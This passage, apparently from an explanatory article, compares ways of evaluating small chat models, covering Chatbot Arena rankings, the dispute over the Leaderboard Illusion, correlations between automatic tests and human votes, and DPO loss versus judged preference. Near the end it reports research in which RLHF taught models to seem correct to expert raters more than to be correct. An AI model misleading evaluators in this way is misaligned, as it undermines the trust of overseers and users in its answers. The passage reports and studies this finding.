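| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 22.6 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 103 | 24.4 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 110 | 30.0 | 60.8 |
| Tülu 2 70B, after DPO | 119 | 22.1 | 61.7 |

The small models ranked far below the top, but they had caught up with some much larger or once-leading models. Llama 3 8B matched or slightly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gemma 2 2B ranked above a DPO-trained model with 70 billion parameters. Newer small models have come out since. The ranking covers only finished chat models, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from that of a better base model.

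AlpacaEval's judge rated Gemma 2 2B well above both Llama models, but human voters ranked it below them. Gemma also scored below both on IFEval, though the two Llama models came in the opposite order from the voters' ranking.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that Chatbot Arena favours large companies. Many of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. Using records of 2 million votes, Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions there shortly before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is likely to be one that chance has raised.

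To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena, as the site's operator is now called, replied that the margins of error were about ±20 points, so the two scores were consistent. A 17-point lead corresponds to winning only 52% of the time.

Arena also rejected the paper's estimate of how much private testing helps. The paper gives two simulated gains, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers' technical note, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues chose. In the organisers' own simulation, based on real votes, the gain was around 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and it shrank as new votes came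 in. The organisers also say that helping a company find the version people like best is part of a benchmark's purpose.

The organisers have the stronger argument about the size of the inflation. But if the same model can get two scores 17 points apart, a gap of that size between two small models with similar margins of error is not evidence that one is better.

Part of the argument over data is about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the site and gave 40.9% instead. The paper's similar figure, 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

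The retirement of old models matters more for small open ones. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing about 88% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones, often without announcing it. A retired model keeps its old votes while users' requests change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%. A retired model's rating may therefore be out of date. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

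Singh and colleagues also tested what a small model gains from training on the site's conversations. They gave a 7-billion-parameter base model SFT on three mixtures of data:

| Share of Arena conversations in the SFT data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. As Arena pointed out, GPT-4o judged this test and no people voted. The experiment is good evidence that training on similar requests raises a small model's score with an AI judge, but it doesn't show how much human votes would change.

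### How well automatic tests match the votes

Developers often defend an automatic test by citing its correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the test and the Arena's voters put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Dubois and colleagues reported in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that estimating win rates at equal response length raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07).

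The correlations in Liu and colleagues' study of 23 models are lower:

| Test | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 0.919 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 |
| IFEval, strict | 0.880 |
| AlpacaEval 2, plain | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 |

Every test Liu and colleagues checked agreed with the votes less well than its developers had reported at release. AlpacaEval had one of the largest drops, and length control no longer helped. It scored Gemma 2 9B above Llama 3.1 405B, which voters had ranked 52 places higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models in their study are harder to tell apart. They also used the style-controlled ranking, which didn't exist when Dubois and colleagues made their comparison, so the two studies measured agreement against different rankings.

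IFEval's close agreement with voters' rankings is surprising, because it mostly checks things like word counts and keywords. The likely reason is that the 23 models range from 2 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. Stronger models tend to be better at following constraints and at everything else people like, so the two rankings agree even if voters never think about word counts. In the same way, shoe size predicts reading ability very well across a whole primary school, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is useless for comparing two children in one class.

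The agreement is weaker when the models are closer together. Among the seven lowest-ranked models in Liu and colleagues' data, which include all three small ones, the correlation is about 0.54 for IFEval and 0.11 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Seven models are too few for a precise figure, but it would clearly be wrong to rely on 0.98 here.

The SFT and DPO checkpoints of one small model are even closer to each other, and the training may have targeted the test. Constraint training raised Tülu 3 8B's IFEval score to 92, but a judge rated its answers worse. In *AlpacaFarm*, raters simulated with language models ranked training methods almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.98. Excluding systems that the researchers hadn't trained lowered the correlation to 0.94. But people and the simulated raters disagreed about which of two SFT versions of the same LLaMA model was better.

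### When a lower training loss doesn't please people

Developers also compare checkpoints by their DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, tested whether a lower loss leads to answers that judge models and people prefer. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, varying which layers DPO could change.

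With the same number of trainable parameters, training only the middle third of the layers gave a lower loss than training all of them. The difference was 0.0086 for Qwen 7B and 0.0057 for Llama, and three repeated runs of each suggest it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the losses were still close to DPO's starting value of 0.693, and even the best block of layers in Qwen 7B only reached 0.675.

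The judge models did not consistently prefer the versions with the lower loss. For Llama, both judges that compared pairs of answers preferred the version with training spread over all layers. For Qwen 7B, one judge preferred the version with training in the middle layers, and two found no clear difference. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen had a lower loss when all layers were trained at full strength than when only the middle ones were, yet its judge rated the two versions almost identically. At 14 billion parameters, those two versions showed no clear difference in either loss or judge ratings.

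The human test covered only the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. It compared a selected block of layers near the middle with full-strength training of every layer, which changes about three times as many parameters. Three people voted on 120 prompts for each model:

| Model | Selected layers preferred | Tie | All layers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 114 | 100 | 146 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 133 | 69 | 158 |

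Training all the layers came out ahead in both results, but the margins of error include no difference. For Qwen, the lead is 9 percentage points, give or take about 12. Halving that margin would take roughly 480 prompts instead of 120, which helps explain why developers rarely use human raters to compare two versions of a small model.

The raters were the paper's three authors. They didn't know which version was which, and they read Chinese translations of the answers, which can hide awkward English or add awkwardness. The votes compare two ways of doing DPO, so they don't show whether people preferred either version to the model before DPO. A judge model did score the trained versions higher than the models before DPO, by 0.2 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.4 at 14 billion, on a five-point scale.

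### Liking an answer and getting something done

Human preference is a reasonable guide to usefulness when people can easily judge what they are rating, such as the tone of an email, but it is less reliable when they can't check the content, as Gudibande and colleagues found with imitation models.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this problem on reading questions and programming exercises with answers that a computer could check. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference training used for InstructGPT. People with relevant expertise judged whether the models' answers from before and after this training were correct. Their approval rose more than correctness did, so the training had partly taught the models to be convincing.

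InstructGPT's raters, AlpacaFarm's crowd workers and Chatbot Arena's voters all judged models' replies. A more direct measure of helpfulness would be the quality of the letter or program that a person finishes with the model's help. None of these projects measured what people could accomplish with a small model before and after tuning.
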